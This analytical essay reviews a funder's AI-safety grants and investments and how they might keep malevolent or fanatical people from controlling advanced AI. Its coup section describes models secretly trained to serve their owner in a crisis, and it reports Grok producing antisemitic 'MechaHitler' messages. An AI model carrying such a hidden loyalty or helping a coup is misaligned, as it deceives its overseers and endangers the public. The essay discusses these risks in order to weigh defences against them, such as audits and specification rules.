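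These controls can backfire by raising tension with China and encouraging it to make its own chips. They also provide more of a delay than lasting protection, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

Chip controls don't help much if a hostile government can steal a finished model. Training a model is expensive, but the result is a set of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy. The essay cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND to argue that AI companies aren't ready for attacks by the most capable states. Companies have a commercial reason to guard their models, but they wouldn't bear most of the harm if a fanatical regime got hold of one, so it makes sense for governments or charities to support better security. Better security does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

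### AI-enabled coups

Neither measure stops someone who is already inside the company or government that controls the AI. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. One route they discuss, as Althaus and his co-authors summarise it, is a secret loyalty. A company's head might, for example, train a model to behave normally for everyone but to side with him in a crisis. If the army and the civil service later adopted the model, both would be relying on a system secretly loyal to him. Another is exclusive access, in which a small group keeps the most capable systems for itself and uses them to plan, hack or persuade while its opponents have only weaker ones.

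The main defence is a rule in the model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. The rule would forbid the AI to help with a coup, even if the company's executives or senior officials ordered it to. An AI trained to obey the law would also refuse, since coups are illegal, but a leader could get round that by changing the law first. Auditors could search models for hidden loyalties, and good security would make such loyalties harder to insert. If companies published their specifications, outsiders could check which orders a model is supposed to refuse.

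The Forethought researchers also recommend sharing access to AI capabilities more widely, so that no small group has a monopoly. This partly conflicts with chip controls and tight security, which are meant to keep capabilities from spreading. Sharing access among a country's courts, legislature and opposition would avoid most of the conflict, but opening it to everyone would not.

Fanatics have often come to power by force, as Lenin and Mao did, and Hitler tried a coup before he turned to elections. Yet the authors think fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt an AI-enabled coup, partly because AI could make a coup possible with little bloodshed and so tempt people who would shrink from violence. The bigger difference would come afterwards, since a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might cause vastly more suffering than an ordinary ambitious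 person. The defences against a coup are the same for either kind of person.

### The character of AI and the rules that come after

An AI could also be fanatical itself. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". If people ever lose control of very capable AI systems, how much suffering follows could depend on the character of those systems. Althaus and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to be compassionate, honest and moderate.

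The essay advises against removing fanatical texts from the training data. Such filtering works poorly, and a model that knew nothing about *Mein Kampf* would be worse at arguing against it. The essay instead recommends adding examples of humility and impartiality, then training the model on a written constitution, as Anthropic does with its model Claude. Standard tests for fanatical traits could help companies decide when not to release a model, and regulators could set minimum scores. Such tests could prevent accidents and shame careless companies, but a developer who wanted a fanatical AI would ignore them.

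The last proposal is about how people would share power and resources once very advanced AI exists. The philosopher William MacAskill once suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. Under that scheme, a fanatic could do whatever he liked to any beings he created in his own share. If everyone voted on everything instead, fanatics would probably lose most votes, but they could trade their support for harmful concessions. Requiring large majorities would make those concessions harder to win, but it might let a minority block very good plans.

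The authors propose a founding charter that forbids anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Nearly everyone could accept such a rule, and it doesn't require anyone to judge who is a fanatic. They leave open how anyone would enforce it across interstellar distances. For now, it is by far the most speculative item on their list.

### Spreading power or choosing who holds it

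Some readers think the essay focuses on the wrong danger. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, argued that magically removing fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan, who in the commenter's view simply wanted an empire. The Mongols and the European colonisers could do what they did because they were far stronger than their victims. On this view, the danger is concentrated power, whoever holds it, and the remedy is to give people the means to fight back.

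One of the essay's authors replied that a wand that might have prevented or softened eight of the ten worst atrocities would be well worth having. The author argued that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and may be willing to compromise. The author also argued that wars are more likely when rivals are about equally strong, and counts the period of US dominance from about 1990 to 2015 among the most peaceful for wars between states and for mass atrocities. On this view, the values of whoever has power matter most.

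The claim about wars between states is reasonable, but the one about atrocities is weaker, because the Rwandan genocide of 1994 happened in the same period and American dominance didn't prevent it.

The commenter answered that values can change, and that no known mathematics rules this out for a powerful AI. They argued that people can only be sure a powerful thing will stay kind if they can influence it against its will, which already means having a share of the power. A commenter on the EA Forum reached a similar view with a different argument. They asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, and preferred rules that make every decision-maker answer to the people affected.

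Spreading power among many rulers is also dangerous if each can do as he likes at home. The essay points out that a fanatic with only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale. But its example of American dominance supports its critics as much as its own argument. The United States was far stronger than any rival, but its presidents had to face voters, courts and a free press, and left office after eight years at most. A person in sole command of a superintelligent AI might face none of these limits. His good character would then be the only safeguard, and it would be lost if he changed or someone worse replaced him.

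## What the grants and investments have paid for

The grants with a published amount add up to $18 million, all of it for research on cooperation between AI systems rather than work on malevolent or fanatical people. The funder has also supported several groups whose work could help keep AI out of such people's hands, but the size of those grants isn't public.

Most of the recipients' names come from the EA Forum or from Granted AI, which is less reliable. The amounts come from the recipients and from CLR, which advised the funder on grants in its early years.

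| Recipient | Amount from the funder | Date | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | May 2021 | Cooperation by AI systems |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon University | $3 million | September 2021 | Game theory for AI agents |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | not public | from about 2020 | Research on s-risks |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | not public | probably before July 2022 | AI policy |
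| Institute for Law & AI | not public | not public | AI law |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | not public | not public | AI policy |
| Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, New York University | not public | not public | Moral status of animals and AI |
| Eleos AI, Rethink Priorities and a second New York University centre | not public | not public | AI welfare and other research |

Both known amounts date from 2021. The funder gave away roughly $40 million across 2024 and 2025, so most of its recent giving can't be traced to a recipient and an amount.

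### Grants for work on malevolence itself

None of the published grants is expressly for research on malevolence or fanaticism, and the named recipients do not include Clare Harris or any academic psychologist. The closest is the grant money for CLR, which has worked on malevolence among many other subjects.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists malevolence as the charity's second focus area for the coming year. CLR had briefly looked into grants that might reduce the influence of malevolent people, and decided that it needed to understand the area better before recommending any. Its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reports less progress on malevolence than hoped, because a key member of staff was ill for most of the year. It also lists three grants or investments that the funder had made partly on CLR's advice, to Anthropic, the Cooperative AI Foundation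 and Carnegie Mellon.

In 2020 and 2021, a long essay had set out the idea, but very few people were working on it, and CLR had not figured out what a good grant would be. This is a fairly innocent explanation for the lack of early grants, but it doesn't explain the later years, when the funder had given malevolence and fanaticism their own heading.

The finances of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) give a rough idea of the sums involved. In 2020 the funder promised to contribute about its "fair share" of CLR's costs. CLR said its reserves would last 6.5 months without the funder's commitments and 7.3 months with them. On a 2021 budget of $1.83 million, the extra 0.8 months comes to about $120,000. The funder probably gave more in total, since a year later CLR warned that it might have serious difficulty keeping up its work without the funder's support. But most of CLR's work was on bargaining,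 forecasting and conflict between AI systems, so only a small part of any general grant can have paid for research on malevolence.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, names Macroscopic among its donors on its *About us* page and describes its current focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Work on harmful propensities overlaps with the risk, raised in the 2020 essay, that AI itself could have malevolent traits, but it has much less to do with the risk of a cruel person controlling an obedient AI.

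All four members of the funder's 2021 board had held posts at CLR. Donnelly, the funder's president, chaired CLR's board that year. Althaus sat on that board until December, when Vollmer, a former director of CLR, replaced him. Kestenholz had been a part-time operations analyst at CLR until 2020. CLR was also advising the funder and depended on its money.

The arrangement probably affected which grants the funder considered. The Center on Long-Term Risk was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but said it had failed to compare causes systematically and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its network. It could easily have missed a psychologist who had a promising test for dark traits but no contacts in effective altruism.

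### Policy research that might help

Other recipients work on rules for AI in general. Their work could make it harder for a malevolent person to gain control of a powerful system, even if they don't study personality.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the older groups in the field, relaunched as an independent nonprofit in 2021 with the stated mission of building a global research community on the governance of advanced AI. GovAI lists Polaris among its main institutional funders under its original name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, so the money probably arrived before the name changed in July 2022. Most of GovAI's money had come from the foundation Open Philanthropy. GovAI's former staff have gone on to governments and leading AI companies, so it may have some influence on who can use powerful models and under what rules. How much of that influence bears on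 malevolent people is unknown.

The evidence for a grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is weaker, because only Granted AI mentions it. IAPS says in *Governance* that all its money comes from nonprofit philanthropies and individual donors, which is consistent with a grant from Macroscopic but doesn't confirm one. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, is IAPS's fiscal sponsor, meaning it provides the legal entity through which IAPS operates. Granted AI lists both as recipients, but the two listings could refer to the same grant.

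IAPS does at least work on one relevant defence, compute governance, which is among the subjects its three-month fellowship covers. The fellowship drew 240 applications for 2026. A fellow who found a better way to catch chip smugglers would make it harder for a fanatical regime to train its own advanced model. The same research would also help a government that only wanted an edge over its rivals.

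### How a grant to LawAI could keep AI from a tyrant

Macroscopic gave a grant to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), and some of LawAI's work deals directly with people who already hold power. The grant's purpose isn't public, so it may have paid for any of LawAI's work or for general expenses such as salaries and rent.

LawAI is a think tank that researches AI law and advises policymakers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its core team grew from 20 to 28 people in 2025, and it held a workshop on "law-following AI", which is AI that obeys the law even when the person in charge of it orders it to break the law.

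A president who wants to fake evidence against the judges who keep ruling against him now needs investigators, technicians and prosecutors, and some of them may refuse or talk to a newspaper. If AI agents did all that work and obeyed him, he wouldn't need those people. A law-following agent would refuse, as an honest official would, because faking evidence is a crime.

For a grant to lead to that refusal, lawyers would first have to work out what obeying the law means for a machine. An agent may operate in several countries at once, and many laws are vague or conflict. Developers would then have to train models to follow the resulting standard reliably. The government would have to buy only such models and test them, and the rule would have to stay in force under a president who wanted to get rid of it. LawAI can do much of the legal work and advise lawmakers on what the government should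 buy, but it can't train the models and has little control over what a determined president does.

If each of these four steps independently had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and even a 6% chance could justify a grant if the alternative was permanent tyranny. But it would be wrong to count a legal grant as direct protection, because all four steps would have to succeed first.

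A president might also replace a law-following system with one that obeyed him. Cullen O'Keefe's "Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments", which LawAI published in May 2026, takes its title from the US Senate's constitutional role in approving treaties and senior appointments. If the legislature had to approve major AI systems in the same way, the president couldn't quietly replace one. This requirement would complement law-following AI by controlling who can change the system. Neither safeguard would help much if the president's loyal followers also controlled the Senate.

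American law doesn't bind foreign rulers, and LawAI's work on this problem is closer to compute governance. LawAI lists a 2024 commentary by O'Keefe, "Chips for Peace", on how the United States and its allies could lead on safe AI. It also lists a report on the powers that US agencies already have to oversee the most advanced models. Agencies can use these powers without waiting for Congress to pass a new law, though the president may be able to dismiss an agency's head.

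Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends LawAI. It reports that LawAI has given legislators valuable guidance and that people LawAI trained have gone on to influential policy jobs. This is some outside evidence that LawAI reaches lawmakers, but it doesn't show that any law has changed as a result or that a malevolent person has been stopped.

A grant to LawAI would make sense even to someone who had never read the essays on malevolence or fanaticism, because limits on illegal orders also protect people from careless or merely ambitious officials. The grant is easier to defend for that reason, but it is also harder to count as funding for this priority.

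### Cooperative AI and AI welfare

The largest known grant gave $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. The foundation was announced in the journal *Nature* on 4 May 2021. In its statement on the grant, the funder mentioned future generations and the benefit of all humanity, but not malevolent people.

The new Cooperative AI Foundation said in its *Announcements* that its first major grant, of $500,000, would go to Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon. Polaris also gave the lab $3 million directly, which it committed in September 2021, according to the EA Forum. The lab studies game theory, the mathematics of how one party's best choice depends on what others choose, and applies it to AI agents. The foundation also gave $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt's work at Oxford on how several AI systems learn together.

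Some of this bears on Althaus and Baumann's worry about people who readily make threats. If AI systems became better at reaching agreements, fewer disputes would end in war. But an AI that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat, which a cruel ruler could use for extortion. Research on cooperation could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it makes threats less profitable or only more believable.

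The grants for AI welfare are even less directly related to keeping malevolent people from controlling AI. New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program is a past grantee, and EA Forum links Macroscopic's entry to the May 2024 announcement of a $6 million endowment for the program. The entry doesn't give Macroscopic's share of the endowment, so the $6 million can't be added to the funder's total. Research on AI welfare wouldn't stop a sadist from getting digital minds to torture, but it could matter if he did, because people would first have to recognise that those minds could suffer.

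### The stake in Anthropic

The funder has also invested in companies, most notably Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic (2021) named it among the investors in its $124 million Series A funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The funder also joined the $580 million Series B, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Anthropic didn't say how much each investor put in, and the size of any stake the funder still holds isn't public.

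The Series B is an awkward example for efforts to keep dangerous people away from AI. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and two other investors in the round, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to it. Fraud is very different from sadism, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to misuse AI. Still, a company founded with safety in mind took money from people whose honesty others had badly misjudged, and the funder invested alongside them. How much investors' character matters depends on what power their shares give them.

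Investors choose only a minority of Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

This structure gives some protection against a malevolent billionaire who tries to buy control of the company. It gives less protection against insiders, because much depends on the character of a few trustees and executives, and it doesn't protect the models from theft. It also weakens one possible defence of the funder's investment, that a shareholder who cares about safety can steer the company.

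A better defence is that the shares may pay for grants. If Macroscopic sold them, Anthropic would lose nothing and the buyer would collect any later profit. But that is a reason to keep the shares, not to have bought them in 2021, when the money went to Anthropic and helped it build more capable models. Whether that reduced the danger depends on whether Anthropic made the rest of the industry more careful or just added another competitor.

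The stake also creates a conflict of interest. Macroscopic supports groups that advise governments on how to regulate companies like Anthropic, and strict rules could lower the value of Macroscopic's shares. GovAI and IAPS refuse donations from for-profit organisations, but this doesn't exclude a nonprofit whose wealth depends on an AI company. Having several funders may not solve the problem. GovAI is also funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, whose main donors, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both invested in the Series A. None of this is evidence that a funder has pressured a grantee. Macroscopic could reduce the concern by publishing the size of its stake and its rules for handling the conflict.

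### Testing companies and chips for rent

A copy of Macroscopic's portfolio page also lists Apollo Research, Gray Swan and the San Francisco Compute Company, but doesn't give the sums invested. Apollo tests AI models for deception, and its methods might help uncover secret loyalties that could enable a coup. Gray Swan tests how easily users can trick models into breaking their rules, which is more useful for stopping outsiders who want help with an attack. Neither kind of test prevents a model's owner from ignoring the results.

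The San Francisco Compute Company is the hardest to reconcile with the priority of keeping malevolent people from controlling AI. It runs a market where customers can rent large groups of AI chips for short periods. This helps universities and small safety groups that can't afford a long contract, and it may keep a few giant companies from controlling all the computing power. But chip controls are meant to keep that power from dangerous people, who might be able to rent chips they can't buy.

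A careful rental market might be safer than selling the same chips outright. Rented chips stay in a data centre, where the operator can check who the customer is, watch for unusually large jobs and cut off access, whereas a smuggled chip cannot be recovered. But if customers could hide behind shell companies, or split a huge training run among several accounts, a fanatical group could get around the controls.
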